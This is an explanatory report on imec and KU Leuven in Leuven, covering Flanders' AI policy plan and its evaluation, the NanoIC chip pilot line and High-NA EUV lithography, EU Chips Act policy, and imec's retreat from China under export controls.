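# Imec, KU Leuven and Flanders' AI policy plan: Leuven's part in Europe's chips and AI governance

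## Who funds and steers imec and KU Leuven's AI research, and what does Flanders' AI policy plan do?

Leuven is a university town east of Brussels, in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking north of Belgium. It has KU Leuven and imec, a non-profit research centre for chips and digital technology that grew out of the university in 1984. Chipmakers and the companies that build their machines work at imec on manufacturing steps that no factory uses yet. At KU Leuven, computer scientists research AI and lawyers work on the AI Act, the 2024 EU regulation that sets duties for AI systems and models according to their risk. The Flemish government helps fund all of this work. Since 2019 it has also run the Flanders AI Policy Plan, in which both institutions take part.

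CiTiP, KU Leuven's Centre for IT and IP Law, does much of the legal work and is also a partner research group of imec. Leuven.AI, the university's institute for artificial intelligence, brings together AI researchers from across its faculties. Imec is much larger, with more than 6,600 employees and more than 600 partner companies in its research programmes. Some of those partners are competitors, such as TSMC of Taiwan and Intel of the United States. In 2025 imec presented work on transistors made of extremely thin materials, having done one part with each company. The partners also include equipment suppliers such as ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, which agreed in March 2025 to install its whole product range in imec's cleanroom.

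Imec receives public money from several governments. In 2025, the EU's chip partnership signed a grant for NanoIC, imec's pilot line for chips beyond the 2-nanometre generation. Spain and Andalusia support a planned cleanroom in Málaga, and Germany and Baden-Württemberg support a chip design centre in Heilbronn. Imec's board of directors chooses its management. It appointed Patrick Vandenameele as chief executive from April 2026, with Luc Van den hove, chief executive for 17 years, as the new chair.

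### Who holds which powers

In Belgium's federal system, the regions hold most economic powers and the language communities control education, and each is responsible for research in its own areas. Flanders has merged its regional and community governments, so a single cabinet in Brussels pays for universities, chip research and business support.

The federal government has a smaller role in AI. In 2024, according to the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, the federal economy ministry was coordinating the AI Act's implementation in Belgium, and the federal government set up an independent ethics committee for data and AI. A national "convergence plan" from 2022 has nine pillars, but the regions run the concrete programmes. A federal fund for applied AI research has €3 million a year. Wallonia, the French-speaking south, has its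 own AI programme, whose largest research project has a budget of €32 million for 2021 to 2026.

The EU makes the main rules for AI and shares the cost of large infrastructure. Flanders therefore has a good deal of money to spend on AI but few rules to make about it, which partly explains why its plan is mostly a list of subsidies.

### What Flanders pays imec for

Imec's yearly grant is much larger than anything in the AI plan. *Beleids- en Begrotingstoelichting Economie, Wetenschap, Innovatie en Industrie*, the explanatory note to the 2026 budget by Flanders' minister-president and innovation minister, Matthias Diependaele, puts the grant at €160.0 million, up from €157.6 million in 2025 because of indexation. Flanders also funds three other "strategic research centres" this way: VIB (biotechnology), VITO (sustainable technology) and Flanders Make (manufacturing). Imec receives about 42%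 of the four centres' combined grants.

Imec's grant comes under an agreement that runs from 2022 to 2026. It pays for strategic basic research, meaning new research with an eventual application in view, and for earmarked activities. These include projects that respond to a demand in industry or society, support for start-ups, and working demonstrators meant to bring nanotechnology closer to a licence or a new company. Some of the grant goes to university research groups and to joint projects in which doctoral students train, although the budget lists it as imec's money.

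The government has the most influence over imec when it renews their agreement. Diependaele scheduled a thorough evaluation of imec for the spring of 2026 and negotiations in the autumn on an agreement for 2027 to 2031. The budget indicators used between renewals are fairly crude. The four centres together produced five spin-off companies in 2024, against a target of nine a year averaged over five years, and filed 219 patent applications, for which there is no target. Diependaele concedes that the value of the companies and patents matters as well as their number, and has officials looking for better measures.

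### The plan of 2019

The Flemish cabinet approved the AI plan on 22 March 2019. The Flemish Government's *Vlaams Beleidsplan Artificiële Intelligentie* (2019) cites a comparison of 41 countries by the consultancy McKinsey, which put Belgium in the second of four groups, behind a first group made up of the United States and China. The Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and Finland were ahead of Belgium on many indicators. The Brussels Times' *Flanders launches action plan on artificial intelligence* puts the plan's cost at €32 million a year and reports that Philippe Muyters, then the minister responsible, told the press that Flanders lacked the scale and public budgets of the United States and China and would have to specialise.

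Of the AI policy plan's budget, €12 million went to research, €15 million to the use of AI in companies, and €5 million to ethics, education and training. The plan cost about a fifth of imec's grant, which the OECD puts at €150 million for 2022.

Ministers chose to create no new legal bodies. A steering group of at most twelve people, drawn from government, research and business, would follow the plan. It had two leaders: the department for economy, science and innovation, and VLAIO, the Flemish agency that subsidises innovation in companies. VLAIO spent the €15 million through its existing subsidies, in which it reserved money for AI proposals. The €5 million paid for three new initiatives as well as courses in digital skills:

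- the Knowledge Centre Data and Society, which advises on the legal, ethical and social sides of AI and brings together groups from KU Leuven, Ghent University and the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB);
- the Flemish AI Academy, which, as the OECD's *Flemish AI Academy* (2025) describes, has coordinated AI courses since 2020 and develops new ones where it finds gaps;
- amai!, a citizen science programme that involves the public in developing AI.

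The research money went to what became the Flanders AI Research Program, which imec coordinates. The first cycle joined the five Flemish universities, the four strategic research centres and Sirris, a research centre for the technology industry. It was to take research from a formulated idea to a technology that works in the laboratory. The OECD's *Flemish Policy Plan AI* (2025) lists four challenges around which the partners organised the work. One was to support complex decisions with data science that people can trust and act on. Another was to run AI in real time and at low power on devices at "the edge", outside the data centre, which suits a chip institute like imec. The other two were to develop AI systems that cooperate with one another and AI systems that communicate easily with people. Researchers were to try out the results in use cases, particularly in health care and manufacturing.

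The plan never covered most of Flanders' public spending on AI. For 2024 the OECD counts €153.5 million, of which the plan accounts for €35 million. The other €118.5 million passed through the ordinary channels for research and innovation, mainly VLAIO's subsidies for company projects and, at some €22 million, the Research Foundation Flanders, which funds academic research on the applicants' own initiative. (The OECD's table also attributes €35 million a year to the research programme alone. That is the sum for the whole plan; the programme gets well under half of it.)

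### What the evaluators found

In 2023, as the first cycle ended, the department that led the plan hired the consultancy Technopolis to evaluate it. *De evaluatie van het Vlaams Beleidsplan Artificiële Intelligentie* (Van der Graaf, Scholten and colleagues, 2023) concentrates on the research part and gives less attention to business adoption, ethics and training. It draws on interviews, an expert panel, and an analysis of publications that stops at the end of 2021, two and a half years into the programme.

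The evaluators judged the research to be of high quality and often among the leaders internationally. Publications and citations were rising, although Flemish researchers published less in journals than colleagues in other countries. Flanders had spent about €55 million on the programme over the cycle, nearly three quarters of it on staff. Participants had won seven grants from the European Research Council. They attracted €2.50 of outside funding for every euro of subsidy in 2020 and €3.40 in 2022, but relatively little of that came from private sources. Two thirds of the young researchers the evaluators interviewed wanted to keep working in Flanders.

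The expert panel also believed that the joint programme had achieved more than separate grants to the same institutions would have. This may well be right, but it is a judgement, because there was no comparison group and several of the programme's indicators, such as all AI publications from the participating groups, counted work that would have existed anyway.

The software was a weaker point. Researchers were supposed to share their methods in "toolboxes", packages of code that others could use. The programme sorted these by maturity, from established toolboxes through software libraries to research algorithms. Some had a great deal of impact, but the panel considered others to be only repositories where researchers had stored their code. Van der Graaf and colleagues recommended hiring seven research software engineers to develop and maintain such code, which suggests that the programme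 had too few people doing this work.

VLAIO had reached several thousand companies, but the evaluators could not establish what effect this had on them. The companies exploring AI were mostly those that already led in innovation. The rest often lacked the digital basis for it, so VLAIO offered them awareness campaigns, coaching and advice. Demand for two of the subsidies, one for joint AI research projects and one for growing small businesses, fell short of the budget. The Flemish AI barometer, a survey of AI use in companies, showed hardly any change between 2021 and 2022, and the evaluators concluded that an effect on the economy as a whole was unproven.

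That last finding deserves some caution, because one year is a short interval, as the evaluators point out, and adoption was slow in neighbouring countries too. The survey also largely predates ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to how Flemish companies use AI now. The criticism of the plan's design holds up better. The plan's goal was to "give an impulse" to digitalisation and AI adoption, which is so vague that spending €32 million a year would almost certainly achieve it. Only one indicator of the research programme had a target, a 50% rise between 2019 and 2023 in the number of different organisations in publicly funded projects, and the programme passed it easily. The research, business and ethics parts each had their own money, managers and aims, and little beyond the steering groups connected them, so nobody was clearly responsible for getting results from university laboratories into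 companies.

### The second cycle

The government renewed the plan on 22 March 2024, extending it to 2028. It added ILVO, the Flemish institute for agricultural and fisheries research, to the research programme, bringing the number of partners to eleven. They now work on two challenges instead of four. "AI-driven data science" includes machine learning, reasoning and the analysis of images and sound. "Situated AI" deals with systems that perceive and act in a physical or social setting. Each challenge has a work package on responsible AI. The declared aim is the successful adoption of AI in four application areas: health, industry, planet and energy, and society.

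The government partly followed its evaluators on measurement. The programme now has one key indicator, the number of new companies that come into contact with it each year, and about twenty secondary ones. This responds more closely to the complaint about business uptake than the old indicators did. But the key indicator doesn't show whether those companies use AI, and Van der Graaf and colleagues had suggested measuring the share of Flemish companies that use at least one AI technology.

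The government has hardly followed the evaluators' advice on funding. They wanted five years of funding, with the last two partly dependent on a review in the third year. They wanted people at some distance from the field to do that review, not the programme's own international advisory board. The government did approve a five-year work plan, which the partners had drawn up under imec's coordination, but it still grants the subsidy one year at a time, and the partners can use it only within the calendar year. The evaluators also thought a larger budget worth considering, but there has been no clear increase. The programme receives €14.0 million in 2026, against about €12 million a year in the first cycle, and at least some of the difference covers wages that rise automatically with inflation. The government has also abolished one of the two undersubscribed subsidies, the one for growing small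 businesses, as part of a general round of savings.

The table gives the main amounts for 2026 from Diependaele's note.

| Flemish budget, 2026 | € million |
|---|---|
| Grant to imec | 160.0 |
| Flanders AI Research Program, all eleven partners | 14.0 |
| – share of KU Leuven | 3.9 |
| – share of imec | 3.5 |
| Flemish AI Academy and amai! | 2.1 |
| Knowledge Centre Data and Society | 0.8 |

KU Leuven and imec together receive just over half of the research programme's funding. Imec's share equals only about 2% of its grant, so it influences Flemish AI research much more by coordinating the programme than through the money it receives from it. KU Leuven receives considerably more from the parallel Flemish cybersecurity plan (€7.0 million for research in 2026) than from the AI programme.

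Among the smaller initiatives, the Knowledge Centre was evaluated in the first half of 2025. The evaluation was very positive about its services and critical mainly of its governance, and Diependaele announced a new agreement for 2026 to 2030. The budget note leaves open whether support for the AI Academy and amai! will continue.

### Computing power and the vision of 2026

The 2019 plan dealt with researchers and companies and offered little computing power, which has since become the expensive part. In 2025 Belgium applied to host an AI Factory, the EU's name for an AI supercomputer with expert staff who help companies and researchers use it. Belga News Agency's *Flanders bids to host European AI innovation hub in Zellik* reported that the project would cost €80 million, half of it from the EU, with one site at Zellik near Brussels and another at Charleroi in Wallonia. Imec was to lead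 the project. Diependaele defended the bid as a matter of "strategic independence".

In October 2025 Belgium obtained an AI Factory Antenna, which has an AI Factory's support services but relies on machines elsewhere. Imec coordinates this too. According to the Flemish Supercomputer Centre (VSC), the Antenna has 23 partners, a planned start in April 2026, and €10 million for three years, half from the EU's supercomputing partnership and half from Belgian governments. Its users get time on LUMI in Finland and JUPITER in Germany. This may be enough for companies that need help more than hardware, but it does not give Flanders the independence that Diependaele had in mind. Flanders does have its own research supercomputer, and has budgeted €6.4 million a year for the next one, at the VUB.

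In June 2026 the Flemish government followed with a broader vision document on AI in education, business and government. It includes a High AI Council, which would advise on public-sector use of AI and on AI's effects on the labour market. The first sum to become known was €10 million for a framework for AI in teaching, which education minister Zuhal Demir asked the five Flemish universities to design, according to Belga News Agency's *Flemish universities to develop AI framework for education*. About a quarter of primary school teachers in Flanders already use AI tools, as do nearly half of teachers in the later stages of secondary school. Schools will still decide how they use AI, but the government will provide safety rules so that each school does not have to judge the legal and technical risks alone.

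## What do the NanoIC pilot line and the High-NA EUV scanner add to Europe's chipmaking?

NanoIC, the pilot line that opened at imec on 9 February 2026, costs €2.5 billion, far more than the sums in Flanders' AI plan. A pilot line tests new chip technology at near-industrial scale before mass production. NanoIC is intended for chips "beyond 2 nanometres" and is the largest of five pilot lines that the EU supports under the Chips Act, its 2023 regulation on chip research, production and crisis preparedness.

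### What "2 nanometres" means

Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process after a length. A smaller number means a newer process, which packs more transistors into the same area. The number was once close to the size of something on the chip, but for many years it has only been a label. The generations after 2 nanometres have names such as A14 and A10. The A stands for ångström, a tenth of a nanometre, so A14 nominally means 1.4 nanometres. In imec's *High NA EUV lithography*, an article of February 2026, Geert Vandenberghe says the finest metal lines in both generations have a pitch (the width of one line plus the gap beside it) of 20 nanometres or less. The finest lines in an A14 chip are therefore about 10 nanometres wide, roughly seven times the length in the name.

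### What a pilot line does

A laboratory can show that a new kind of transistor works, but a factory has to make billions of them on every wafer and cannot easily interrupt production to try an unproven step. A pilot line has industrial machines and full-size wafers but no products to deliver, so engineers can change one step and see how it affects the rest.

NanoIC works on logic, memory and the wiring that connects them. Tyndall National Institute's *NanoIC Pilot Line* describes the intended result as stable "baseline flows", meaning complete sequences of manufacturing steps that others can build on. Suppliers can test new machines or materials within these flows, and chipmakers can use them to assess improved processes. The flows are to reach levels 4 to 6 on the EU's nine-level scale of technological maturity, where level 6 is a demonstration in a realistic environment. Even if NanoIC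 meets all its goals, a manufacturer would still have to develop the process further before selling chips made with it.

### From a design kit to a test chip

Start-ups and universities would mostly come to NanoIC with a design. To create it, they need a process design kit (PDK), the files needed to design a chip for a given manufacturing process. The kit contains models of how the transistors behave, rules for how close together the lines may run, and usually some ready-made circuit blocks. The designer loads the kit into design software, simulates the circuit, turns it into a layout and checks the layout against the rules. The layout then goes to the manufacturer, a step called tape-out. The manufacturer makes the masks and processes the wafers, and the designer measures the test chips to see whether they match the simulation.

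Design software is expensive and design kits for new processes are hard to get, so the Chips Act also pays for a cloud-based design platform. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2026), which accompany its plan to replace the Chips Act, describe progress up to May 2026. Every member state had a competence centre where small companies could ask for advice and training. The Commission had selected the platform's coordinators, the teams that help users set up their designs, and a cloud contractor. It was still negotiating with the main suppliers of design software and expected the first full-scale facilities to be working by the end of 2026. The platform is to include the pilot lines' design kits.

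An older service, EuroPractice, already gives more than 600 European universities low-cost design software for training and access to commercial chip factories. A university that wants a working test chip today would probably use it. A design kit for a process beyond 2 nanometres lets designers explore what a future chip might do, but its models partly predict the behaviour of transistors that nobody yet makes in quantity. The annexes refer to "(virtual) prototyping" and describe the five pilot lines as "operational to varying extents".

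### Who pays for NanoIC, and how much of it exists

The EU contributes €700 million of the €2.5 billion, and national and regional governments contribute another €700 million, according to the European Commission's *EU invests €700 million in newly opened NanoIC* (2026). ASML and other companies provide the remaining €1.1 billion.

Tyndall National Institute, one of the partners, lists a lower EU contribution of €448 million, which is only the grant from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. NanoIC also has a grant from Digital Europe, which pays for digital infrastructure and skills, and this presumably accounts for the remaining €252 million. Both grant numbers appear in optics.org's *imec opens NanoIC pilot line to drive innovation in sub-2 nm SoC* (2026).

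In February imec inaugurated a 2,000 m² extension of its cleanroom, which covers more than 12,000 m². According to optics.org, the NanoIC project will install more than a hundred new tools over five years, at imec and at five partners: CEA-Leti in France, Fraunhofer in Germany, VTT in Finland, CSSNT in Romania and Tyndall in Ireland. Imec also needs another 4,000 m² cleanroom to bring the pilot line up to full speed, and had not started building it when the extension opened.

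This makes the official timetable look optimistic. The European Court of Auditors reported in *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025) that the Commission expected the first four pilot lines, including NanoIC, to reach full capacity by the end of 2026. The auditors also noted that there had been little competition to host the pilot lines. The Commission had discussed the technologies at length with industry and the leading research organisations before it called for proposals, and applicants then had three months to respond. The auditors did not doubt that the pilot lines were relevant, and the people they interviewed were positive about them. But few organisations other than imec could have made a credible bid for NanoIC.

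### How High-NA EUV prints finer lines

NanoIC's most important machine is a High-NA EUV scanner, the newest form of extreme ultraviolet lithography. Lithography is the printing step in chipmaking. A scanner shines light onto a mask that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip, and mirrors project a smaller image of it onto a wafer coated with resist, a light-sensitive film. Chemical development and etching then turn the image into lines and holes. A formula named after the physicist Lord Rayleigh gives the smallest feature that a scanner can print:

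smallest feature = k1 × wavelength / NA

EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can collect. Fine patterns on the mask send light out at wide angles, and if the optics miss that light, the details disappear from the image. The factor k1 depends on the rest of the process, including the resist and how light falls on the mask, and cannot physically go below 0.25 for a single exposure. Ordinary EUV scanners have an NA of 0.33, while High-NA scanners have 0.55. The table shows the difference this makes.

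| | NA 0.33 | NA 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest feature with k1 = 0.33 | 13.5 nm | 8.1 nm |
| Smallest feature at the limit, k1 = 0.25 | 10.2 nm | 6.1 nm |
| Depth of focus, relative to NA 0.33 | 100% | 36% |
| Area of one exposure | 26 × 33 mm | 26 × 16.5 mm |

So even with a perfect process, an ordinary EUV scanner cannot quite print the 10-nanometre lines of an A14 chip in one exposure. Chipmakers can still use it to make these lines by splitting the pattern over several masks and exposing the wafer once for each. According to imec, the most critical metal layers of A14 and A10 chips need three or four masks with this method, but only one with a High-NA scanner. Each extra mask adds time, cost and another chance of misaligning the pattern.

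High-NA images also have more contrast. When Vandenberghe's team printed holes and pillars at a pitch of 29 nanometres, their sizes varied 18 to 42% less than with an ordinary EUV scanner, and the resist needed about 60% less light. For years, designers have had to draw the densest layers with lines running in one direction only, so a connection between two neighbouring lines had to go through another layer. High-NA lets them draw lines that turn corners again, which can save area or a layer.

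The wider aperture reduces the depth of focus, the range of heights over which the image stays sharp. Depth of focus shrinks with the square of the NA, to 36% of what it was, so the resist has to be thinner. In imec's *Preparing High NA EUV for high-volume manufacturing*, an interview from July 2024, Steven Scheer expects a depth of focus two to three times smaller.

The second drawback is that each exposure covers only half the usual area, because High-NA optics shrink the pattern twice as much in one direction as in the other while the masks have stayed the same size. The largest AI processors do not fit in that area, so their designers have to divide them into smaller chips or print two halves that join exactly, which engineers call stitching. Vandenberghe still lists stitching, depth of focus and random printing defects among the unsolved problems.

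Each exposure also covers a smaller area, so a wafer needs more of them, and the scanner uses more electricity because its parts have to move faster. Imec nevertheless estimated, using a model that assumes 220 wafers an hour, that replacing a double exposure with a single High-NA exposure would cut the emissions of that part of the process by 30%. The first production scanner processes 175 wafers an hour (van Gerven, 2025, *ASML ships first high-NA EUV production scanner*), so the real saving could be smaller.

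### From Veldhoven to Leuven

ASML and imec started preparing for High-NA in 2018. On 3 June 2024 they opened a joint laboratory in Veldhoven, the Dutch town where ASML has its headquarters. The lab was built around a prototype scanner, the EXE:5000, which chipmakers could use to develop their processes before they had a machine of their own.

ASML (2024) announced at the opening that the first exposures had produced lines 10 nanometres wide at a pitch of 20 nanometres. Lines at a 16-nanometre pitch, which imec calls a world record, followed later in 2024. Those lines were printed in resist, whereas a chip needs metal lines that conduct, and Vandenberghe acknowledges that the practical pitch limit for metal lines will be coarser than 16 nanometres.

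The work since then has moved closer to what a factory needs. In February 2025 imec (2025) presented the first electrical tests of metal lines at a 20-nanometre pitch. The tests used long winding lines, which stop conducting if they break anywhere, and interlocking forks, which show whether neighbouring lines touch. Imec reported a good yield, meaning that most of the lines worked. Later that year it made ruthenium lines at an 18-nanometre pitch. In May 2026, imec's *World first* (2026) announced a quantum bit device made with High-NA EUV, a first use of the technology outside ordinary logic and memory.

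The newer scanner, an EXE:5200, reached Leuven in March 2026. TrendForce's *imec Secures ASML's Most Advanced EXE:5200 High-NA EUV for Sub-2nm* (2026) reported the delivery on 19 March. The Commission had described NanoIC as the first European facility to deploy the most advanced EUV machine in February, before the scanner arrived.

The researchers exposed wafers in Veldhoven but did part of the work before and after exposure in Leuven. With a scanner in imec's own cleanroom, they can run the whole sequence in one place and learn from their mistakes faster. optics.org's *imec installs advanced high NA EUV system* (2026) mentions better alignment between layers and higher throughput as further gains.

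The scanner may not be fully ready, however. In *Imec receives the world's most advanced High NA EUV system*, imec announced that it expected the scanner to be fully qualified, meaning shown to meet its specifications reliably, by the fourth quarter of 2026. The Veldhoven laboratory would stay open in the meantime. As of early December, imec does not appear to have announced that qualification is complete.

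### Where the chips are made

ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reports that Intel has already been using High-NA EUV in volume production since July 2026, for some layers of some of its Panther Lake laptop processors. Intel does this in Oregon. The processors do not depend on High-NA, because Intel can print the same layers on ordinary EUV scanners with equal yields, but it gains valuable experience. By September, Intel and ASML had processed more than one million wafers with the technology, according to ASML (2026).

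High-NA EUV scanners are still unavailable more often than chipmakers would like. They were available 84% of the time in July, and ASML was aiming for 90% in the fourth quarter (van Gerven, 2026, *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end*).

Of the first five High-NA scanners, two went to Intel and one each to TSMC, Samsung and the Veldhoven laboratory. Unsurprisingly, none went to a European chipmaker. European companies are strong in power electronics, microcontrollers and sensors, which do not need the fine lines these scanners print.

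Research in Leuven leads to the production of chipmaking machines in Europe. ASML builds the scanners with optics from the German company ZEISS, and each costs about $380 million, according to Cutress (2026) in *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon*. There is so far no comparable route from imec to a European factory for the most advanced chips. Even some of imec's less advanced technology goes abroad. In December 2025, optics.org reported that UMC of Taiwan would mass-produce imec's silicon photonics, which uses light to move data.

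The main aim of the Chips Act was to raise the EU's share of the world chip market to 20% by value in 2030. The European Court of Auditors considered this very unlikely, citing the Commission's own forecast of 11.7%. An earlier strategy had failed similarly. European capacity grew by 63% between 2012 and 2022, but capacity elsewhere grew faster, so Europe's share fell.

Money is a large part of the explanation. The Act was to mobilise €86 billion in public and private investment by 2030. The auditors cite a 2022 ASML estimate that a 20% share would take about €251 billion. The Commission controlled only about a tenth of the public money in the plan and depended on governments and companies for the rest.

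The Act also allowed governments to subsidise factories that are the first of their kind in Europe. The auditors counted 13 existing or possible projects, four of them approved. Only two involved processes below 5 nanometres, and the chipmaker behind them had put both on hold. Approvals have since picked up, and the European Commission's *Commission marks more than 20 investments to boost semiconductor supply* counts more than 20 decisions, with over €33 billion of public and private investment. But a chip factory takes four or five years to build, so those approved later will add little by 2030.

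The 11.7% forecast may now be too high. It dates from 2024, and the market has since grown mostly in products that Europe hardly makes, so Europe's share could fall even if its factories produce much more. European Parliament Research's *Chips act 2.0* (2026) forecasts that the world market will grow by 90% in 2026, to $1.51 trillion, with AI infrastructure and its memory chips among the main causes. It puts the EU's current share of world production below 10%.

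### Should Europe build a leading-edge plant?

On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the Act with Chips Act 2.0. The new act would keep supporting pilot lines and move their work closer to industry. It could also fund new or upgraded lines for technologies such as complementary transistors, which stack one type of transistor on another. Imec also foresees High-NA being used for these transistors.

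The possible "strategic projects" in the annexes include a European factory for leading-edge chips, with facilities for combining several chips in one package. It would cost €20 to 40 billion, eight to sixteen times as much as NanoIC. The Commission also describes a memory chip factory for €15 to 30 billion and a programme for leading-edge chip design for €8 to 12 billion.

The main argument for the plant is security of supply. Europe needs advanced chips for AI, defence, health care and cars, and depends on foreign factories for them. The Commission has an example in the 2026 memory shortage, when manufacturers moved capacity to the memory that AI processors use and European industries could not get enough of the ordinary kind. A plant in Europe could also give sensitive users more control over who handles their chips, and it would give companies a place to use what NanoIC develops. It would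 do rather little for Europe's market share, since even €40 billion is less than a sixth of what ASML thought necessary to reach 20%.

Those who would rather spend the money on research and design can point to the lack of customers. European Parliament Research's *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026) notes that the Commission's impact assessment lists weak demand for advanced chips made in the EU among the underlying problems. A factory this expensive has to run nearly full to pay for itself, and Europe has few companies that design the chips it would make. The factory would also need a partner with mass-production experience, which NanoIC cannot supply. It would not make Europe independent either, since the auditors consider total autonomy in chips impossible.

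Chip design is attractive because a design company needs far less capital than a factory, and the annexes attribute a large share of the industry's profits and technological control to design and intellectual property. In November 2026 the EU backed European chip designers with €525 million, according to Euronews' *EU bets €525 million on home-grown chip designers* (2026). This is a small start compared with €8 to 12 billion.

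But a European designer without a European factory still has to order its chips abroad. The annexes propose guaranteed access to leading foundries or European pilot lines, but a pilot line can make only prototypes, not millions of processors. Better designs alone do not remove the risk that another country could cut off supplies.

The case for supporting design companies first seems stronger, because a plant without customers would probably need subsidies for as long as it ran, while design companies could later become its customers. But if Europe waits until these companies are large enough to fill a factory, it will need another four or five years to build one. The Commission wants to support the plant and design companies together, and would put €3 to 4 billion of public and private money into the design companies.

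Industry had asked for more modest aims before the proposal appeared. *Chips Act 2.0* (2025), by the digital companies' trade association DIGITALEUROPE, called for "realistic, market-driven objectives" across the whole supply chain. *From Crisis to Strategic Vision* (2025), by the manufacturers' association Orgalim, criticised the first Act's overambitious targets, slow procedures and narrow scope. The proposal's annexes would still measure Europe's share of the world market, but they set no target for it.

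The proposal is not yet law and needs the approval of both Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. It has gone to Parliament's industry committee, and neither Parliament nor the Council appears to have settled its position by early December 2026. Parliament's researchers found that the impact assessment lacked operational objectives and should have included more on the limits of its data. The European Committee of the Regions, which only advises, adopted its opinion on 2 December. Its *Chips Act 2.0* calls for faster procedures and less paperwork for companies.

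The money depends on a separate negotiation over the EU budget for 2028 to 2034. In *Multiannual Financial Framework 2028-2034* (2026), ESIA, the European chipmakers' association, asks for EU funds reserved for semiconductors. The Commission's first step toward the leading-edge plant may be an informal call to find out which companies are interested.

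## How does the rivalry between the United States and China affect imec?

The United States wants to keep the most advanced chip processes, the kind that imec develops, out of China. Ten years ago imec still saw China as a growing market. It has since given up most or all of its work there and is expanding in countries allied with the United States.

### The retreat from China

In 2015 imec, the Chinese telecoms company Huawei and the American chip designer Qualcomm helped SMIC, China's biggest chipmaker, set up a research and development company. In October 2018 China's premier, Li Keqiang, visited imec and praised the "vast business opportunities" of the Chinese market. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, a list of foreign organisations to which nobody may supply American technology without a licence. It added SMIC in December 2020.

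By 2021 imec had fewer than five people in China and did no research there, as Luc Van den hove, then its chief executive, said in an interview published in The Japan Times. It still took part in a scholarship programme for Chinese postdoctoral researchers, and local media reported that it had just joined a semiconductor industry association in the city of Wuxi.

In 2024 the Flemish economy ministry, which oversees imec, told Politico that the centre had "drastically" scaled back its work with Chinese partners. In *Imec is backing off from China*, van Gerven was not surprised, because imec's partners were already retreating under American pressure and imec wanted money from the Chips Act, to which governments would probably attach conditions. Jo Brouns, the Flemish economy minister at the time, had also said that imec had to focus mainly on "like-minded countries". Imec itself said only that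 it had "refined" its policy. Techzine's *Imec forced to cut ties with China* reports that imec was completing its existing commitments in China and that Van den hove had recently called it the "Switzerland of semiconductors".

Van den hove later said that imec worked with Chinese organisations only on "non-critical" technologies and was "winding them down at a very high speed". Anda Bologa quoted this in a 2025 article for CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis in Washington. Christopher Cytera and Sara Oversteyns quote the same words in another CEPA article that seems to be older, so the quote may describe the situation in 2024. Van den hove does not explain in either article what counts as non-critical. He may mean work that needs no export licence, or imec may have set a stricter limit of its own.

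By November 2026, imec's wind-down of its collaboration with China appears to be complete, or nearly so. *En Málaga podremos hacer cosas que en Bélgica están totalmente prohibidas* (López, 2026), an interview with the director of imec Spain, refers to the end of that collaboration.

### Which export rules apply in Leuven

EU law requires a licence to export certain "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, from the EU. The law also covers technical know-how, so emailing a controlled manufacturing recipe from imec to a company in Shanghai would count as an export. Published results and basic scientific research are exempt. Belgium's regions handle these licences, and in Flanders the Strategic Goods Control Unit decides on them.

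Flanders still allows some dual-use exports to China. It authorised more than €700 million of them between 2013 and 2023, more than for any other country, and refused over thirty applications, according to Belga News Agency's *Flanders blocked seven export licences in 2024 over fears of diversion*. Exports to China fell in 2024, when Flanders also stopped a shipment of chips worth €1.4 million to a Chinese industrial client. The figures cover all Flemish exporters, so they don't show how much imec sent or whether any of the refusals concerned it.

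American rules can apply in Leuven in several ways. Imec may need a US licence to pass on controlled technology received from an American partner, even to a recipient in a third country. Under the "foreign direct product rule", some goods made outside the United States also need a licence if their makers used American technology or equipment. Since 2022, US citizens, wherever they work, have also needed permission to help with advanced chip production in China. Imec's partners include Intel and the American equipment maker Applied Materials, so most of its advanced processes probably use American technology.

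An organisation that breaks these rules can itself lose access to American technology, which imec could hardly do without. Van den hove already stressed in 2021 that imec strictly followed export rules, including American ones. Techzine's *Imec* reports that he later described complying with US sanctions and phasing out cooperation with China as parts of the same policy.

Victor De Decker and Marcus Loiseau criticise this arrangement in a policy brief for the Egmont Institute (2025), a Belgian foreign-policy think tank. In their account, imec sided with Washington when it had to choose between American and Chinese partners, and Belgian policymakers had no say. Their source is a talk that Van den hove gave in Washington, which CSIS, a think tank there, published as *Understanding imec* (2024). The criticism is only partly fair, because Brouns had publicly asked imec for much the same thing.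 But no Belgian government wrote the American rules, and none can exempt imec from them.

Export licences do little against theft. In 2018 the newspaper De Tijd reported that Belgian authorities had deported a Chinese researcher at imec on suspicion of espionage. Van den hove confirmed this and said that others had also broken imec's code of conduct, and that the incidents were not confined to one nationality. Recruiting only Europeans as a precaution would hurt imec. One in three of its researchers comes from outside the EU, according to Belga News Agency's *One in three Imec researchers comes from outside the EU*. Katia Segers, the Flemish MP who requested the figures, considers such recruitment vital because fewer students are choosing technical subjects.

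### Could Europe use imec as leverage?

Chipmakers use imec to try out future processes, and they need ASML's machines to mass-produce the most advanced chips. Together, imec and ASML form a European "choke point", a place in the supply chain where one supplier can hold up everyone else. Bologa believes Europe could use it as a weapon against China's chip ambitions and American tariffs. In *Rede*, a speech at imec about the new pilot line, the Prime Minister of Belgium put the idea more gently, saying that when the world builds the future, "it cannot do so without Europe".

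The argument is much stronger for ASML than for imec. A chip factory soon runs into trouble if it cannot get its ASML scanners repaired. Imec works two to three generations ahead of the factories, so a company shut out of imec would feel the effect only years later, and tariff disputes move faster. American companies could also take some of the work to other research organisations, such as the Semiconductor Research Corporation in the United States, though none has as broad a research programme as imec.

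Imec has hardly any cooperation with China left to withhold as leverage. It still cooperates extensively with the United States, but would be among the first to suffer if it withheld that cooperation. Companies provide about three quarters of imec's budget, and De Decker and Loiseau observe that it increasingly depends on companies outside the EU. Few large new electronics companies have emerged in Europe, and imec's older customers there, especially in cars and consumer electronics, have stagnated.

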